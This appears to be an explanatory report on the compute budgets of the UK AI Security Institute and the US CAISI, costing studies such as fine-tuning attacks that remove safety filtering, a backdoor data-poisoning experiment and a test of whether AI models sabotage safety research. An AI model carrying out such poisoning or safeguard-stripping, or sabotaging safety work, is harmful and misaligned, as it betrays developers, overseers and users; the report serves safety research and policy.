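
Much larger open-weight models are now available. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and developers may download, fine-tune and run the model themselves, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis lists a four-bit format for the weights, so a copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and found that it trails the leading American closed models.

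The table shows what the attack from *Deep Ignorance* would take on each model, with 305 million tokens and chips of 96 gigabytes.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Chips to run it | Chips to retrain it in full | Chips to train an adapter | GPU-hours for one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 11 | 167 | 11 | 81 |
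| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15 | 467 | 16 | 264 |

The chip counts are minimums, and the GPU-hours assume that training updates every weight. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computation. If the software needs Kimi K3's frozen weights in 16-bit precision, training the adapter takes about 60 chips instead of 16.

At $3 per GPU-hour, one attack on Kimi K3 costs about $800. Retraining the model in full would use 467 chips for just over half an hour. An institute with a small budget could easily pay for this, but it would have to find a provider willing to supply 467 connected chips for so short a time. A share of a large public supercomputer suits this kind of work well. A specialised hosting firm might also provide the machines, and CAISI has published a notice seeking firms to host open-weight models.

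Real attacks take longer than the table shows, because hundreds of chips spend part of their time exchanging data, and mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. A model this large may also need more or fewer than 305 million tokens. With ten times as many tokens, the attack would take 2,640 GPU-hours and cost about $7,900.

One run is rarely enough. Li and colleagues trained each of their models three times at every learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step). Trying four learning rates on Kimi K3, with three runs each, would take about 3,200 GPU-hours.

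The tester must then find out what the altered model can do, which can take more compute than the attack. The set of 78 hacking tasks from the previous section uses up to 39 billion tokens. At two operations per active weight and token, running all of them on Kimi K3 would take as much as 11,300 GPU-hours, more than 40 times as much as one fine-tuning run. If the average attempt used a sixth of its limit, as UK AISI's costs implied, the test would still take about 1,900 GPU-hours, or five days on an otherwise idle machine with 16 chips. It makes sense to compare the 12 altered models with a short test and give the full set of tasks only to the most dangerous one.

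### Filtered protein models

In October 2026, UK AISI and several partners published a similar study of biological models (Maiwald et al.). Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation changes a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and the makers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had left viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Before this study, nobody had measured how well that precaution withstands fine-tuning at different model sizes.

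Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of proteins and the others on filtered versions. The filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the collection, to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, almost 5%. The team compared how well the models filled in hidden amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch.

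The filters weakened predictions for viral proteins far more than for other proteins, and this difference grew with model size. Unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins considerably better at the largest size than at the smallest. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. In the largest models, the filter lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, and most of this loss came from a single family of viruses.

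Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Restoring the largest model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). The range is wide because the team scored this model at only four points during the fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues convert the range to 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour, assuming the chip reaches 34% of its peak speed. At the slower speed used for the table above, the same work takes 19 to 33 GPU-hours. Restoring the ability to predict mutations took less than half as much compute.

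In its list of publications, UK AISI describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A separate study by Scale AI, Princeton University and others found that filtered biological models such as Evo 2 may retain dangerous knowledge, and that common techniques can recover it.

The compute needed to restore a model rose faster than the model's size. The largest model had 20 times as many weights as one with 150 million, but took at least 30 times as much compute. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the trend between those two sizes continued, restoring a protein model with 100 billion weights would cost roughly $2,700 to $14,000. Projecting so far from so few models is very uncertain, but a small company or a well-funded group could afford even the higher figure.

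These estimates also assume that the attacker has the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. They see some promise in restricting data, because the models learned about a virus family mainly from that family's own proteins. The study measures predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet has a reliable way to infer the second from the first.

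The team's compute budget limited its training of the models, but not its attacks on them. It used the public supercomputer Isambard-AI and trained each model for 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 in the original work on this type of model. The loss from filtering was still growing when training ended, so the study probably understates the effect of filtering on a fully trained model. Because training is expensive, the team also trained each model only once, which makes it harder to separate the effect of model size from chance.

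*Deep Ignorance* also used far more compute for training than for attacks. Training one of its models took about 15,600 GPU-hours. EleutherAI and its partners did all the training under a contract worth $476,000, while the attacks ran on the British Isambard cluster. For the protein study, the rule of thumb gives about 35,000 GPU-hours to train all 23 models, roughly a thousand times the 33 GPU-hours used by its most compute-intensive attack.

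## How much compute independent research needs

Most of the protein study's compute went to training because the models it needed did not exist. The same is true of much independent research, where the institute chooses the question, the model and the method.

Companies' finished models are a poor basis for comparison because they differ in size, data and method all at once, and the companies keep many of the details secret. Researchers therefore train their own models or work directly on the weights of existing ones, including copies saved partway through training where the developer has published them. Studying an existing model this way usually takes far less compute than training one.

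### The data-poisoning study

Data poisoning means planting documents in the text that developers collect to train their models. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that much of this text comes from the public internet, so almost anyone can add to it. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous number of documents, so large models seemed harder to poison.

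*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. A team from UK AISI, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. This is a fairly harmless substitute for the hidden behaviours that worry researchers, such as obeying dangerous requests.

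At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Those models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect.

The team needed so many models because it varied one thing at a time. It trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the most efficient use of a given amount of training compute. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. This gave eight combinations of size and text. The team trained each combination with three different numbers of planted documents, and repeated every version three times to allow for chance.

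In its account of the work, Anthropic says earlier poisoning studies were small because of the compute that training requires. It also cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In the team's tests, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the hidden behaviour, but the tests used small models and a simple form of that training.

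Anthropic probably supplied the compute to train the 72 models. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran these experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. The acknowledgements credit Baskerville, a public supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, with a smaller set of experiments. They also list Isambard-AI, another public supercomputer, without naming an experiment, so it may have run part of the main experiments. If Anthropic did supply the compute, UK AISI's largest published training experiment on poisoning depended on a company whose models the institute tests.

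### What the 72 models would cost

The largest models had 13 billion weights and read 260 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight and token, training one of them takes:

6 × 13 billion weights × 260 billion tokens = 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

Long training runs keep chips busier than short jobs do, so a reasonable speed to assume for an H100 is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak and twice the speed assumed in the earlier examples. At that speed, training one model takes about 14,000 GPU-hours and costs $42,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. At the earlier speed, both figures double.

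Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of about the same speed, so the whole machine would do this work in 2.6 hours if every chip were fully used. Training a model this small would not make full use of so many chips, so an institute would more likely use 64 chips for nine days. Three chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each could hold all the data for training a model of this size, so memory is not an obstacle.

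All 72 models together take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $525,000. The nine largest models account for almost three-quarters of this. The cost rises steeply because a larger model also reads more text. For a model with *N* weights and 20 tokens per weight:

training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Doubling a model's size therefore quadruples the compute needed to train it. If Souly and colleagues had made every model ten times larger, up to 130 billion weights, the study would have taken 17.5 million GPU-hours, or more than four months using all of Isambard-AI.

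The experiments on Baskerville show how much less compute researchers need when they start from an existing model. EleutherAI released its Pythia models with their training code and copies saved throughout training. Souly and colleagues took a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, saved halfway through its training, and continued training it with planted documents mixed in, which taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. Three hundred training steps, at about 2.1 million tokens each, take roughly 18 GPU-hours, whereas training this model from the beginning takes about 8,600.

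In the low-compute experiments, success again depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the text, which supported the main finding. These experiments also let the team try many more mixtures of clean and planted text, and observe how the hidden behaviour slowly weakened during further training on clean text. But this method works only when a developer has published far more than the final weights, and most developers of open-weight models have not.

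### Research models and frontier models

The table compares the poisoning study with the training of well-known models, using a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip throughout. The operation counts in the last four rows come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well chatbots change people's minds. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok-3, which is from Elon Musk's company xAI. The three Llama models are from Meta.

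| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 13-billion-weight model from the poisoning study | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | 2.6 hours |
| All 72 models from the poisoning study | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | 32 hours |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | 4 days |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | 33 days |
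| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | 6 months |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 322 million | 7 years |

A frontier training run the size of Grok-3's, roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would occupy Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, for about seven years. Renting the same chips for that long would cost about $1 billion. The run would take about 2,000 times as much compute as the entire poisoning study. The gap between Isambard-AI and what frontier developers use is probably larger than this, since Grok-3 dates from early 2025 and developers also use compute on trial runs before the final one. UK AISI also has to share Isambard-AI with other users.

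The smallest Llama model in the table took about 35 times as much compute as the largest model in the poisoning study, although it has fewer weights. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, whereas the poisoning study used 20 per weight and never more than 40. Companies train small models for this long because small models cost less to run. So it is uncertain whether 250 documents among 15 trillion tokens would be enough to poison even a model the same size as those in the study.

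On these figures, a public body can train small models to study effects that already appear at that scale. It can change the training text, repeat each run and check whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size. Suitable subjects include data poisoning, the filtering of dangerous material and the effect of training on text from other models. With a large allocation, the institute could also train one model like the smallest Llama, but it could hardly train the dozens that a comparison like the poisoning study requires.

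It cannot train a frontier model twice, with and without some ingredient, to find out where a dangerous ability came from. It also cannot test at full scale a safeguard that developers would have to build in from the start of training. It can extrapolate from small models, but effects change with model size in different ways. The number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of sizes, while the effect of filtering on protein models grew with size. In either case, it is very uncertain whether the trend would hold for a training run that uses 25,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the poisoning study.

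To answer these questions, the institute needs a developer willing to run the experiment. Otherwise it has to wait for a large open-weight model and study it after training.

### Research that needs people more than chips

The persuasion study, published in *Science* in December 2025, shows how much an institute can learn without training a model from scratch. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, ran experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the team compared the results with a control group's.

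The team could measure the effect of scale without paying to train the models, because others had already trained them with amounts of compute that varied more than 10,000-fold. On average, models trained with ten times as much compute were 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. OpenAI's later changes to GPT-4o made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both were probably the same size.

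The team could isolate the effect of scale only in models whose weights it had. It gave ten open-weight models the same conversational training, so that they differed mainly in scale, and found that larger models were reliably more persuasive. It found no reliable relation between scale and persuasion among models whose final training companies had done with their own undisclosed methods.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. In the most successful method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and another model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with little compute could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and an institute can investigate that risk without much compute. The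 more persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims.

The team used Isambard-AI, but its compute needs were moderate. If each of the 100,000 training conversations contained 1,000 tokens, training the ten open-weight models would take about 500 GPU-hours at the slower chip speed. Memory would be a greater obstacle, since retraining every weight of the largest model, the 405-billion-weight Llama 3, takes at least 68 chips with 96 gigabytes each. The models sent 668,823 messages, which would have taken about 3,800 GPU-hours if the largest Llama model had produced them all and each had required reading and writing 5,000 tokens. Training and messages together would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of what a single 13-billion-weight model from the poisoning study needs at the same speed.

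Paying the participants probably cost more than the chips. About 91,000 conversations lasted nine minutes on average, or almost 14,000 hours in total. At an assumed $12 an hour, that is about $160,000, before any payment for time spent on the survey questions. The 4,300 GPU-hours would cost $13,000, or about $50,000 if the chips ran at a quarter of the speed the rule of thumb assumes. The GPU figures exclude developers' charges for closed models, including one OpenAI model used to check 466,769 factual claims.

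A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), needed people who were exceptionally good at arguing, and no amount of compute could have replaced them. It compared AI with ordinary participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

### Research paid for elsewhere

UK AISI also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with over £15 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

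By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Over 800 research teams from 42 countries had applied. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* promised another round that summer. The institute has since closed applications. It says on the website of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but that it expects to offer other academic grants.

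The projects need very different amounts of compute. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, which is largely theoretical work. A team at Stanford wants to make the results of training more predictable and plans to test its method "at meaningful scale", which requires training models. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, arguing that it is well placed to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders are at no disadvantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, but the cost of training models supports its argument.

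The average grant is £450,000, or about $600,000. Spending all of it on GPUs at $3 an hour would buy 200,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than it took to train the 72 models in the poisoning study. The largest grants, of £1 million, would not pay for one training run like the smallest Llama 3 model's. In practice, grants buy much less compute because they also cover salaries.

Some of the fund's partners give compute as well as money. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. At the same assumed price, the credits would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours. An equal split among 60 projects would give each about 37,000 GPU-hours, enough to train two models of the largest size in the poisoning study. Theoretical projects may not need their share, so a team that trains models might get several times as much.

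The fund pays for research that checks on the AI industry, and part of its money comes from that industry. Its largest disclosed contribution from an AI company is £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. OpenAI states that its grant does not influence the choice of projects, and researchers still choose their own questions and methods.

Other funders have since paid for alignment research on a much larger scale. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has one of the 60 grants. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it later secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the two countries' governments and will use part of it for its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, now leads a new research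 organisation, Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, this private grant is meant to bring its research closer to parity with the leading AI companies. The grant is more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project, and $52 million of it depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much compute they need.

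## What the UK AI Security Institute has

UK AISI has not disclosed a supercomputer of its own. It gets time on the public machines of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), but neither the institute nor the government seems to have published how much. It also has about £66 million a year, part of which pays for the use of closed models. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030 but has not announced how much of the new capacity will go to the institute.

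### From priority access to a dedicated track

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised the institute priority access to the AIRR in November 2023, but did not say how many chips or hours it would get. The AIRR's main machine, Isambard-AI, was not yet running. Before that machine, Britain's largest systems with AI chips had only a few hundred older chips each, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on its design. A first phase of Isambard-AI was working by October 2024. At the end of June 2025, the government still expected the full machine to be fully operational "soon", according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for researchers who wanted to use the machine.

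In July 2025, the government made the promise more definite in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), guaranteeing the institute a dedicated track on the AIRR for testing models, attacking their safeguards and analysing risks. A dedicated track gives the institute capacity to use as it chooses, whereas priority access alone only moves a user's jobs up the queue. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, has its own track on the same terms. The roadmap does not give the size of either track.

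On its website, the AI Security Institute claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". This is the value of whole machines, which the institute shares with universities, companies and other public bodies. Much of the sum probably refers to machines that nobody can use yet. The AIRR's first two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, made up a phase worth £300 million, and the large national supercomputer planned for Edinburgh does not exist yet. The claim may also be out of date, because the same page gives the institute's grant funding as over £15 million, the figure from July 2025.

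The institute's own share could be worth far less than the figure on the website. Isambard-AI costs a little over £300 million. If the institute received 5% of it, that share would be worth about £15 million over the machine's life of five or six years, or 1% of the website's figure.

### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, and DSIT funds it through UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), a physics paper that used the machine, describes this arrangement in its acknowledgements. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each combining an H100 with a CPU. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is much smaller, with about 1,000 Intel chips.

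Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 exaFLOP per second is a peak figure for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, the whole machine runs at about 2.2 exaFLOP per second, roughly a tenth of the advertised speed.

Running all day and all year, it supplies:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

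Spread over five or six years, £300 million comes to between £1.05 and £1.26 per GPU-hour, or about $1.40 to $1.70. That is roughly half the $3 per hour assumed here for renting a chip. The real cost is higher, because the total exceeds £300 million and every machine has some downtime.

The government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), describes the AIRR as a service for researchers, academia and industry, including small and medium-sized companies. These users must apply for time. In the 2025 call, researchers had a week to submit an online form with 17 questions, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. Applicants had to give some evidence that a lack of compute, rather than of expertise, was limiting their work. UK AISI allocates its own capacity, so its usage would not appear in a list of successful applications.

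Demand for the AIRR is high. Sovereign AI, the government's investment unit, reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that more than 200 applications had requested over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would need almost a year and a half to supply this, even if it had no other users. The government responded by doubling the compute available to start-ups that its Sovereign AI Fund supports. A dedicated track protects the institute from this competition, but only for the compute allocated to that track.

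Isambard-AI may also be unsuitable for some of the institute's most sensitive work. Its designers had to support both the institute's mission and open university research, according to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on the machine's security. Only Official, the lowest of the government's three classification levels, applied to the machine. If that is still true, the institute can't use it for tests that contain Secret or Top Secret material.

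This gap is important because secret knowledge was one of the government's reasons for testing models itself. Tests that use such knowledge on an open-weight model would need a different machine, and the institute has not said publicly which one it uses. Other work on dangerous subjects can run in Bristol, where the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran.

### How much a share would provide

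No allocation record, parliamentary answer or audit report seems to give the institute's share. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked for the total capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn on three dates, but did not ask who uses the machines. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the government's plan to spend up to £2 billion on public compute in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

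The table shows how much compute the institute would get from different shares of Isambard-AI, assuming every chip runs all year. The last column uses the estimate of 175,000 GPU-hours for the 72 models in the poisoning study.

| Share of Isambard-AI | Chips, if in constant use | GPU-hours a year | Cost of renting the same at $3 an hour | Poisoning studies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 480,000 | $1.4 million | 3 |
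| 5% | 272 | 2.4 million | $7.2 million | 14 |
| 10% | 545 | 4.8 million | $14 million | 27 |
| 25% | 1,362 | 12 million | $36 million | 68 |

Even a 1% share, or 480,000 GPU-hours, would be enough for about 1,800 fine-tuning attacks on Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model considered here, at about 264 GPU-hours each. But retraining all of Kimi K3's weights takes at least 467 chips at once, and a constant 1% share provides only 54. The institute would have to save up its hours and use a larger part of the machine for a short time. Whether it can depends on the terms of its track, which are also unpublished.

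With the larger shares, the institute would be a substantial research group by academic standards, but it would still have far too little compute to train frontier models.

### Evidence of actual use

Published research shows that the institute uses Isambard-AI and gives others time on it. In the acknowledgements of a September 2026 paper, the non-profit Geodesic Research thanked the institute for access to the machine. One of the paper's seven authors works at the institute.

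*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) is about training examples that teach a model something useful and something harmful together. The team trained a model on documents describing an imaginary setting, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems were allowed to misbehave. They then trained the model on harmful advice labelled with that word and tested it without the word. It gave harmful answers to similar questions 31.5 percentage points less often than a model without this preparation. However, a simpler method that uses only written instructions worked better overall, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

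This is the kind of study for which a public supercomputer is most useful. The main model has 120 billion weights, and the team retrained all of them, which takes at least 20 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Full retraining of the largest model, with 550 billion weights, would take at least 92. The amount of computing was much more modest. Each version of the main model read 600 million tokens in the first stage and about 258 million while it learned to hold conversations:

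6 × 120 billion weights × 858 million tokens = 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes about 860 GPU-hours. The four main versions together would take about 3,400, or less if the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

UK AISI's other known projects on Isambard-AI also used little of the machine's capacity. By the same kind of estimate, the 23 protein models took about 35,000 GPU-hours and the persuasion study about 4,300. With the Geodesic paper, the total is roughly 43,000 GPU-hours, which the whole of Isambard-AI could supply in eight hours. The institute's total use must be higher, and could be many times higher, because these estimates leave out trial runs, failed experiments and confidential work, and assume that the chips work efficiently. But the published record does not show that the institute has or needs a large share of the machine.

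Much of the institute's work can't run on Isambard-AI. In April 2026, it published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI models would sabotage safety research. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, one of them before its release. Another copy of an Anthropic model played the user and simulated the results of the tested model's actions. All of these models are closed, so they ran on machines chosen by their developers. Isambard-AI could at most have helped with side tasks.

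To make the tests realistic, Souly and colleagues compared them with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The staff therefore also use closed models for everyday work, and a share of a supercomputer does not reduce what the institute pays for them.

In an advertisement for a job in its Misuse Red Team, which attacks the safeguards of AI models, UK AISI promised applicants "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute" (applications due by 30 September 2026). A recruitment advertisement is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible for this team. Automated attacks on a closed model use inference, usually on the developer's machines, and even 1% of Isambard-AI would allow more fine-tuning than a small team could easily analyse.

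It is harder to judge whether the institute's compute is "ample" for research that trains models from scratch. Anthropic probably supplied compute for the poisoning study, but this does not prove a shortage, because the full Isambard-AI became available only a few months before the study came out.

### The institute's budget

The institute began with money from the Frontier AI Taskforce, in which the government had invested an initial £100 million. In 2023 the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute now says its funding is £66 million per financial year.

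News reports often give a much larger figure of £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's June 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for its AI plan, including £240 million for the institute. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, close to the institute's own figure of £66 million. A September 2026 opinion article in Mint mentions both the £240 million "it got from the British government in 2025" and the annual £66 million, which could suggest that the institute received both in the same year. The two figures more likely describe much the same funding.

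The £2 billion also pays for expanding the AIRR, under a separate heading. The institute therefore does not seem to need to buy public machines from its own budget, and can spend that money on staff, grants and the use of closed models.

In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research and for technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Straits Times reported the pledge on 24 October in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Budget confirmed the sum four days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The technology industry association techUK, which had asked for more funding for the institute, welcomed the decision in its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

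None of these accounts gives the period the £120 million covers or the share meant for compute. In the same announcement, HM Treasury specified that £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, would cover three years. If the AI Security Institute's £120 million also covers three years, its annual budget will rise by £40 million to about £100 million. Spending it all in one year would bring that year's budget to about £180 million. The wider package includes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these will go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

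The institute does not seem to publish how much it spends on compute, but the salaries in its job advertisement allow a rough estimate of what it can afford. Salaries for technical staff mostly range from £65,000 to £145,000. A hundred people at £105,000 each would cost about £12 million a year with pension contributions, which would leave more than £50 million of the budget for other staff, grants, study participants, offices and compute.

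If the institute spent a tenth of its £66 million budget on compute, that would be about $8.8 million, enough to rent 2.9 million GPU-hours at $3 each, or about 6% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The same money could instead pay for about 190 runs of the full set of 78 hacking tasks at the highest estimate of $46,800 per run, or for 17 tests with week-long tasks at $500,000 each. On these assumptions, the present budget covers a busy year of capability tests, unless new models cost much more or the tasks become much longer.

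### Nvidia's donation

On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA announced a donation of computing time to British researchers for work on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued the donation at $250 million over five years. Most of the time will go to what the company calls the wider British research community, and part to three university groups: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, led by Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, led by University College London; and Imperial College London.

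Nvidia did not name UK AISI as a recipient of its donation, though some coverage could give the impression that it did. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes the institute as background to the donation, and the Austrian magazine *trend* praises the institute's reputation just before saying what the extra computing capacity is for. The institute might benefit as part of the wider research community or through joint projects with universities, but Nvidia did not promise this in its announcement.

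At $3 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would buy 16.7 million GPU-hours, about a third of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. The real amount is uncertain, because Nvidia set the value itself and will supply the GPU time through its British cloud partners. It has yet to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms.

The donation also creates a conflict of interest. Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose models the researchers will study, and could lose sales if the research led to strict limits on AI development. Some of the research will use Nvidia's security software, OpenShell and Sentry, so researchers may have to judge a donor's products. The cloud partners also use Nvidia's chips, so the donation supports the market for those chips.

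Nvidia's involvement does not make the research unreliable, but much depends on who chooses the projects and whether researchers can publish unwelcome results without Nvidia's approval. The announcement covers neither point. OpenAI, by contrast, stated that its grant to the Alignment Project would not influence the choice of projects. Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips, but the government pays for the machine and decides who may use it.

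### Planned machines

The government plans to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 exaFLOP per second in 2025 to 420 by 2030, using both dedicated supercomputers and rented cloud services. The table also includes the Edinburgh supercomputer, which has the same price as the new AI supercomputer but is a separate project.

| Project | Value | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR cloud service | £214 million, with a contract of up to £250 million | Up to four years from the start of the contract | Rented chips for AIRR users |
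| National AI supercomputer | £750 million | Due in 2030 | AI work on a mixture of established and new chips |
| National supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | Originally planned for 2027 | Scientific simulation and AI |

The cloud service could help the institute most with urgent tests. DSIT asked for a basic amount of capacity plus extra chips on demand in *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, a December 2025 notice to potential suppliers. An institute with two weeks to test a new open-weight model could use the extra chips without waiting for other users' jobs to finish. At $3 per GPU-hour, £214 million would buy about 95 million GPU-hours, or 24 million a year over four years. This is half of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, though the money must also cover storage and technical support. Users would reach the service through the AIRR's existing website. The notice only opened discussions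 with suppliers.

DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, from June 2026, describes the new £750 million AI supercomputer. Of that money, £400 million is for new kinds of chips, including £150 million for chips designed for inference, which could suit the institute's capability tests of open-weight models. But the government also wants to help young British chip companies find a first customer. Testers may need to adapt software written for Nvidia chips before using the new ones, and newly released models may not work on them straight away.

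The Edinburgh machine is the least certain of the three. As of June 2026, the government had not yet invited bids to build it, so its original date of 2027 looks optimistic.

None of the plans reserves a stated share of compute for UK AISI. The institute is guaranteed a dedicated track on the AIRR, so the guarantee should also cover the cloud service and the new AI supercomputer, but the government can decide how large the track is. In June 2026 the government doubled the compute for start-ups and did not announce a similar increase for the institute.

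A fixed percentage of the AIRR would be very valuable to the institute. At 5%, it would have 21 exaFLOP per second in 2030, as much as the entire AIRR had in 2025. If it kept the same number of chips instead, its share would shrink as the service grew. In either case it would probably fall further behind the companies it tests, because the government's roadmap forecasts that the most advanced AI work will need 10,000 times as much compute by the end of the decade, while the AIRR is due to grow by a factor of 20.

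## What the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has

CAISI has not disclosed a supercomputer of its own, and it tests large open-weight models on chips in the cloud. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about a ninth of UK AISI's budget, and that money has to cover both salaries and compute. The British government has guaranteed its institute a share of a public machine, but no published agreement seems to give CAISI a similar share.

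### Three figures for one budget

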